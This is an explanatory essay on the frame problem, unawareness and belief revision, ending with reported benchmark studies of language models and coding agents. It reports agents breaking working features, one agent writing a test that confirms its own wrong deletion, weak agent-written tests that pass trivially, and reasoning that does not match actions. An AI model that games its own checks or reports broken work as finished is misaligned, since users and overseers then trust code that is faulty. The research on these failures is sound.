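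Economists usually represent knowledge with a set of possible states of the world. An event E is a set of states, such as all those in which it is raining. `K(E)` is the set of states in which the agent knows that E is true, and `U(E)` is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues required three things of unawareness:

- Plausibility: an agent who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
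- KU introspection: an agent never knows that they are unaware of E, for any particular E.
- AU introspection: an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Standard models also assume necessitation, the condition that an agent always knows whatever is true in every state. Together, these four conditions imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything. Suppose an agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, they are also unaware of `U(E)`. By plausibility, they then don't know that they don't know `U(E)`. But by KU introspection, "the agent doesn't know `U(E)`" is true in every state, so by necessitation they do know it, which is a contradiction.

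Giving up necessitation isn't enough. If we assume instead that an agent who knows something also knows everything it implies, then an agent who is unaware of one thing knows nothing. Any event implies what is true in every state, and the proof shows that an unaware agent doesn't know what is true in every state.

The theorem is about a type of model, so it doesn't support Fauriat. The doctor was unaware of AIDS, so a model that rules this out is a bad model of her. The theorem also assumes, through KU introspection, that people can't identify what they are unaware of, so it doesn't prove this. Dekel and colleagues explicitly allow that someone might know there is *something* they are unaware of.

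Dekel and colleagues traced the trouble to the double role of states, which describe both how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be. An unaware agent's descriptions should be less complete. They sketched a model with additional, subjective states, in which a statement about AIDS could be neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) developed a general model in which several people can be unaware of different things.

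Others think standard models can be saved. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but object that it imposes the conditions on every state. Some states are in a model only to represent what the agent considers possible, and the conditions needn't hold there. They give a three-state model in which all the conditions hold in the state that represents the actual situation, and the agent is unaware of something in that state. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, rejects necessitation, arguing that an unaware agent's knowledge violates it.

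Fritz and Lederman also distinguish failing to attend to something from lacking the concepts to think about it. Dennett's robot R1 knew about the bomb but didn't attend to it, while the robot with no fluent for wet paint lacked the concept. A system can correct a lapse of attention without help, for instance by going through its stored facts again when it has time, but if it lacks a concept, it has to form it.

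### Knowing that something is missing

A system can believe that it has missed something without being able to name it. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* presents a logic that can express this with a formula meaning roughly "the agent knows that there is a statement of which the agent is unaware". Family doctors, for example, know that specialists are aware of helpful things that they are not, and can refer a patient without knowing what those things are.

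*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) corrected a flaw in the logic. An agent could be sure that they were aware of everything, or sure that they were not, but could not be unsure. Every possible world had the same language, and the agent was aware of the same statements in all the worlds they considered possible, so they were aware of the whole language in all of these worlds or in none. In the revised logic, different worlds can have different languages. Suppose an agent is aware only of the statement p. In one world p is the only basic statement, and in another there is also q. If the agent considers both worlds possible, they don't know whether they have missed anything.

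Fauriat writes that a system has no representation of the things it wasn't built to consider. These logics show that it can at least represent them as a group. The logics don't provide evidence that anything is missing, but experience can. A builder who ran into an unforeseen cost on each of her last twenty projects has good reason to expect one on the next, and can set money aside for it.

Engineers do something similar when they design a beam to carry 1.5 times the expected load. If unexpected snow adds 30% to the load, the beam still holds. Fauriat's objection that such safety factors cover only the kinds of failure the engineer has listed is therefore too strong. But the margin does not help if the omitted factor works differently, for instance if the beam rusts through.

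### When a new possibility turns up

Someone who notices an omission has to revise their other beliefs, and Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for this in *Reverse Bayesianism*. They construct the states of the world from the acts a person knows about and their possible consequences, so that each state specifies one consequence for every act. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence increases this to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead gives 2³ = 8, because each old state splits into two.

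Their rule is to keep the ratios between the old probabilities. Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 75% chance that a fault is in the battery and a 25% chance that it is in the starter. She then realises it might be in the wiring, and gives this 20%. The other two probabilities become 60% and 20%, so the battery is still three times as likely as the starter.

The rule also covers possibilities that someone had thought of but ruled out. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but didn't think one could lead to the other. Bayes's rule can't correct a mistake like this, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

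The rule doesn't specify how much probability a new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify where the initial probabilities come from either. That is true, but the mechanic still has no guidance on whether to check the wiring first.

Keeping the ratios can also be ambiguous. Suppose you think your key is equally likely to be under the mat or in the desk drawer, and then you remember that the desk has a second drawer. If your old possibility was "in that particular drawer", the rule keeps the mat and that drawer equally likely, and all three places might get a third. If it was "in the desk", the desk keeps its half, and each drawer might get a quarter. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, discusses Anna Mahtani's counterexamples to the rule. He argues that we need a theory of how a person's set of possibilities changes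 before we can say how to spread belief over the new set.

Other philosophers disagree about how much of the rule to keep. Orri Stefánsson and Katie Steele reject it as a general principle and defend a more restricted one, in joint work that Stefánsson presented in a talk announced by Stockholm University. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, found that arguments which agree on how to respond to new evidence support different rules for responding to new possibilities. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment, because becoming aware of something can be treated as refining possibilities one already had.

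Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine and have beliefs about how likely this is. But no rule of this kind produces the new possibility, so the mechanic still has to think of the wiring.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Fauriat cites the "no free lunch" theorems to support step 4, the claim that every check needs a further check. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 theorem concerns searches of a finite set of points, each of which has one of finitely many values. It applies to any two search methods that follow fixed rules and never examine a point twice. For any sequence of m values, the two methods find that sequence in their first m steps under equally many assignments of values to points. So if every assignment has equal weight, the two methods do equally well on average, by any measure that depends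 only on the values found.

In 1996, Wolpert had published a similar result about learning. If there is no noise, all wrong answers count equally, and every function that might have to be learned again gets equal weight, then every learning method has the same average error on cases outside its training data.

The alternating coin shows what equal weight means. Of the 2^101 possible records of 101 tosses, two begin with the 100 tosses the statistician saw. One ends in heads and the other in tails, so with equal weights a bet on heads is no better than a bet on tails. But giving every record equal weight is the same as assuming that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent. Under that assumption, past tosses contain no information about the next one, so no method could learn to predict it from them.

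The theorems therefore don't establish the regress. They compare the average performance of methods under one weighting, and they don't cover systems that check their own assumptions. If some patterns are more common, some methods outperform others, and a check can find many of the omissions that actually occur. Fauriat concedes that this is the correct reading of the theorems, but concludes more broadly that any useful method must make assumptions it doesn't justify. That conclusion is reasonable, but it goes beyond what Wolpert and Macready proved.

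The regress means that no series of checks can end in a guarantee free of assumptions. Like Dreyfus's regress of contexts, it can stop, in this case at a check that nobody has checked. We then lack certainty, but the earlier checks have still found errors. If one check finds half of all omissions and another finds half of those that remain, only a quarter are left.

### Checks from outside

That calculation assumes that the later check can find what the earlier one missed. If both miss the same things, the later one adds nothing, which is the main reason to look for a check outside the system. Fauriat describes two ways something new can reach a system from outside. Somebody can tell the system about it, or the system can come across it while exploring the world.

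Someone with different training may see a gap at once, as when a specialist notices something a family doctor missed. Outsiders don't need technical knowledge to help. Fauriat suggests they ask under what conditions a result holds, what would change it, how it is most likely to be wrong and what the analysts deliberately left out.

A warning that something has been left out helps only if the people who receive it take it seriously. Fauriat's opening example of a bad frame is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in one of its boosters. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned that the cold might stop the seals from working, and managers overruled them. Fauriat later blames institutions that suppress doubts, which fits this case better than a frame that hid the risk from everyone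 inside the organisation.

Another computer system can also act as a check, but it may share more with the original than its designers realise. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from the same specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Programmers working separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult. And if the specification itself omits something, all 27 programs may omit it too, so their agreement wouldn't show that the specification was complete.

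The results of an experiment don't depend on what anyone believes. If the robot expects a block left in the sun to stay blue but looks and sees grey, it has evidence that its theory is incomplete, even if it has no concept of fading. But it needs a camera that records colour, and a reason to look. People choose their instruments and experiments using the ideas they already have, so an experiment can miss the same things as the theory it tests. Accidents sometimes reveal what was missed. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 after mould accidentally got into one of his dishes of bacteria.

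Exploring also has drawbacks. R1 discovered its mistake about the bomb only by pulling the wagon. Fauriat recommends exploring where it takes little effort and can be undone, and advises leaving a wide margin for surprises elsewhere.

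## Do present AI systems still face the frame problem?

Present AI systems can do without frame axioms, but they still break things they should have left unchanged and overlook facts that matter. How often they do so varies widely between systems.

### Has the problem gone or moved?

On one view, learning has removed the problem. McCarthy's robot needed a premise to conclude that a moved block keeps its colour. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, has no such premises. If you tell it that somebody painted a block blue and carried it into the garden, it will still answer that the block is blue.

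The opposing view is that the problem has moved to the design and training of the network. People chose the training text, the network's design and the training objective, and these determine which features of a situation affect the answer. If nothing in the training text connects cold weather with bombs, the network may treat them as unrelated, much as R1's index would have. An engineer can read an axiom and see what it leaves out, but can't easily do this with billions of connection strengths.

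These views are compatible because the claim that frame axioms are unnecessary is about the technical frame problem, while the claim that the choice has moved is about relevance. Neither claim implies anything about how often a system goes wrong.

Philosophers had a similar argument about connectionism, which models thinking with neural networks, long before large language models existed. Horgan and Tienson suggested that a network might escape frame-type problems if we describe it as a dynamical system, whose states change according to mathematical laws, instead of as a machine that carries out an algorithm.

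Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) concluded in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem* that the frame problem was as serious for connectionism as for its rivals. They considered "intrinsic" representations, which share the structure of what they represent. In a scale model of R1's room, for example, pulling the model wagon also moves the model bomb, so no rule about wagons is needed. Neural networks seemed a promising way to build such representations, but Haselager and Van Rappard questioned whether networks could hold large amounts of complexly structured information and whether the small examples of the time would scale up.

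Their doubt about scale is much weaker now that language models handle long and complex texts. But Samuels's reply to Fodor also counts against treating networks as special. If a computation is feasible whenever it uses only a little information at a time, it doesn't matter whether the machine stores sentences or connection strengths.

### What networks learn about change and relevance

A network can learn what an action doesn't change. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each move adds a disc and flips some of the opponent's discs, while every other square stays the same. The researchers could read the board position from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a board with one disc flipped, the network's next move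 changed to one legal on the altered board.

So the network tracked both changes and non-changes without axioms. Later work found that it did so with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. These usually give the right answer, but unlike a successor state axiom, they don't guarantee it. Othello is also a closed domain with 64 squares.

A language model handles relevance mainly through its attention mechanism. The model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it combines information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that matter more in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention can link "it" to "class". A text of 100,000 tokens contains about 5 billion pairs of tokens, and modern chips are fast enough to compare them all.

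Attention is a substantial answer to the relevance problem for text the model already has, but it gives no weight to anything outside the input. If the temperature outside R1's room isn't in the text, something must still prompt the system to look it up.

The weights can also be wrong. Millière and Buckner report that models which solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of trick questions such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Many critics take such failures as a sign that models rely on familiar, subject-specific patterns instead of general rules. In one study, a model had learned a general procedure for syllogisms, but its knowledge of the world could override that procedure when the two conflicted. People make similar mistakes. Much of this evidence comes from models from 2023 and 2024.

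Millière and Buckner also warn against a "redescription fallacy", which is assuming that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. It would be equally hasty to assume that a model finds what is relevant because it has a mechanism called attention. Either claim has to be tested on trained systems.

### Ten facts about a city

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test language models on the frame problem directly. The model plays a guide in a city and receives ten facts, including that children are playing in a square, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, trains are running late and mimosas are in bloom. A user wants to go to the library, and the model has to decide which facts matter and suggest a route. The prompt adds that the way past the café is closed and that the user wants to take a train to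 a museum afterwards, which makes the late trains relevant.

In June 2025, Oka reported results for 13 models. Each model answered five times without seeing any examples, and ChatGPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria for a maximum of 60 points. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models, Phi-3, averaged 28.0, and Phi-1 scored zero every time. Oka took these results as a sign that some models may be acquiring the abilities that the problem requires.

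Knowing the philosophical literature probably wouldn't help much with this task, since the prompt doesn't mention robots, bombs or the frame problem. The task involves only the easy part of judging relevance. Dennett's robots had to find the facts that mattered among everything they knew or could infer. Here someone has already selected ten facts about the city, and the model only has to sort them. Even R2D1 would have had time to check a list that short.

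The prompt also contains no map, so nobody can tell whether the unstable building is near the library. There is therefore no correct route, and the scores measure how sensible an answer seemed to the grader, which was one of the models in the test. Oka left human ratings for future work. All the models are now old, so the scores aren't evidence about current ones either.

### Keeping track of a changing situation

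A simulated world allows a stricter test, because a program can check the answers. *ActionReasoningBench*, which Divij Handa and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether models can work out what is true after a sequence of actions. The questions cover effects, non-effects and indirect effects, and the indirect effects were especially hard for the models of the time.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) compared 17 fast systems with GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers. Most of the fast systems choose from a list of actions in a single pass without writing out any reasoning. Each system received a goal, a history of actions and observations, and every action allowed next. The 19,663 situations came from household simulations, text games, customer service, coding and similar tasks. Li and colleagues asked separately which action to take and what the current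 facts were, such as where the agent was and what it was carrying.

The factual questions bear on the technical frame problem. For example, if an agent picked up a mug and has only walked around since, the system has to conclude that the agent still has the mug. GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly in 94.3% of situations, and Gemma-4-31B, the best of the fast systems, did so in 88.8%. In another experiment, later events overwrote some facts but not others. GPT-6.1 got 2.6% of the overwritten facts wrong and 2.3% of the others, so having to update a fact caused hardly any extra errors.

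Li and colleagues tested how well AI systems carry facts forward through a long series of actions. They put up to 15 irrelevant steps between the decisive observation and the decision, and no competent system lost more than three percentage points. This makes sense if a system can attend directly to the earlier observation instead of updating it at every step.

Long histories did hurt performance when the agent still had to explore, which requires keeping track of where it has already searched. Once the history exceeded seven steps, accuracy fell from 72% to 48% for JEV, a commercial system, and from 91% to 55% for Clef, an open one. Gemma's accuracy stayed between 72% and 82%.

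### Facts that matter and facts that don't

In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues showed that adding an irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem could make language models get it wrong. Li and colleagues found that some fast systems of 2026 have a similar weakness.

They constructed 1,200 situations with four ordered rules and a default action. The system should follow the first rule whose condition is true. Four facts determine which rule that is, and four others are irrelevant but suggest tempting actions. The history establishes all eight facts. Li and colleagues then restated either the relevant or the irrelevant ones at the end:

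| System | History alone | Relevant facts restated | Irrelevant facts restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 97.4% | 75.1% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2% | 96.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 96.7% | 70.5% |

When these systems chose wrongly, they had nearly always answered separate questions about the four relevant facts correctly. R1 failed in the same way when it had the information that the bomb was on the wagon but didn't use it. Not every system has this weakness. Gemma chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the history alone. GPT-6.1 did so 92.8% of the time, and most of its errors came from misreading a relevant fact.

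In an experiment with customer records, Li and colleagues edited one field so that company policy required a different action. Four strong systems answered every question about the edited records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases. Another system, Eikos-27B, changed its action in 72% of cases and never reacted to an irrelevant edit.

An effective remedy for the situations with four rules is to have the system answer narrow questions about the facts and let an ordinary program apply the rules. Li and colleagues report results for four systems, which choose correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time with this method. But it works because somebody has already written down which facts matter. In the situations from the main benchmark, supplying the correct answers to the factual questions added at most about seven points for all but two systems.

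Additional facts can do harm even when they are true and seem useful. In some household tasks, the agent had seen one of the objects it needed but not another. A summary that included places the agent had not yet visited reduced Gemma's accuracy from 65.9% to 34.1%, because Gemma often chose to keep searching instead of fetching the object it had already found.

These results all concern relevance, but only for facts in the input and actions on a supplied list. They don't show whether a system would identify a relevant fact or action that nobody had mentioned.

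### Software that should have kept working

Coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software, face the technical frame problem in practice. A change should do what the user asked and leave everything else working. Programmers check that existing features still work with regression tests, which run those features and compare the results with the expected ones. Somebody has to write each test, which is rather like a frame axiom for a single case.

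*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how often agents break working features. It used 280 chains of 20 requests each, constructed from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the new feature and all the earlier ones, but the agent never learned the results. Ten models each attempted every chain eight times.

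In 22.9% of chains, Claude Opus 5.5 broke a test that had been passing, the lowest rate of any agent. Kimi K3 had the highest, at 42.8%. If every request carried the same independent risk, these rates would correspond to about 1.3% and 2.8% per request. A single change therefore usually leaves the tested features intact, but the risk of breaking one grows over a chain. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Cuadron and Gupta had language models classify the failures, and for all but one of the agents the most common cause was that it had broken something the request didn't concern.

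Agents also break features when the tests are available to them. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks in a program that compiles mathematical operations, along with its existing tests. Claude Opus 4.7 broke at least one of these tests in 16% of tasks, its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 in 27%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 45%. The improvement between the two Claude models is a reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed limit.

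Some of the damage is indirect. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes a 12-line change in jsoup, a library for processing web pages, that required updates to five tests in three files. OpenAI's Codex CLI ran all the tests to find the ones that now failed, rather than working out what the change would affect. This is a sensible way to handle ramifications when a run takes little time and computing power and is easy to undo. But Codex stopped once every test passed, so it couldn't find tests that still passed but were out of date.

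Agents could protect working features by writing better tests, but *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that they rarely check what should stay unchanged. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming email. It chose a case where all the messages had already been read, so its test still passed when the researchers replaced the function with one that did nothing.

An agent can also repeat its mistake in the test it writes to check its work. In an example from *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark for removing obsolete code, Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed and then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone. That test passed, but an existing one failed.

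Later work depends heavily on these checks. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed projects through three successive changes. When agents had made the earlier changes, at most 24% of the sequences were fully correct at the end. But when the earlier tests still passed, the agents' code was as good a starting point as the developers' code.

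### Can the systems tell when they are wrong?

Models are poor at recognising the mistakes that agents miss. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, and the verdicts were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. This tests self-audit in the sense of checking correctness. The test is hard because the wrong code came from agents that had already declared their work finished, so it contained few of the mistakes that an agent would notice.

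A small amount of outside information helped. When an agent failed a request, Cuadron and Gupta told it only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Starting again without the message didn't help, so the improvement came from the information. For two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. But the repairs also increased the share of chains with a broken test by three to nine points.

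A system's own confidence can also help warn that its answer may be wrong. Li and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 2.6 to 26.6 percentage points across the fast systems. Gemma was 98% confident on average but right only 79% of the time. JEV's confidence was more useful. In the situations with four rules, Li and colleagues asked JEV again whenever its confidence was below 70%, this time adding its own answers about the facts. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 93.2%, and JEV needed a second attempt in 38% of situations.

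Low confidence can indicate that an answer is probably wrong, but not what the system missed. Confidence also applies only to the supplied options, so a system could be very confident in the best action on a list that omits the right one.

Asking a model to explain itself is not a reliable way to find out what it missed. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can be invalid when its answer is correct, and that training on nonsensical reasoning can improve the answers. Li and colleagues found a related mismatch between what systems say and what they do. In 37% of JEV's errors on a set of household tasks, it had correctly identified the facts and the next sub-goal when asked separately, but chose an action that didn't fit them. GPT-6.1 showed the opposite pattern, naming the expected sub-goal in only 35% of situations but choosing a correct action in 95%.
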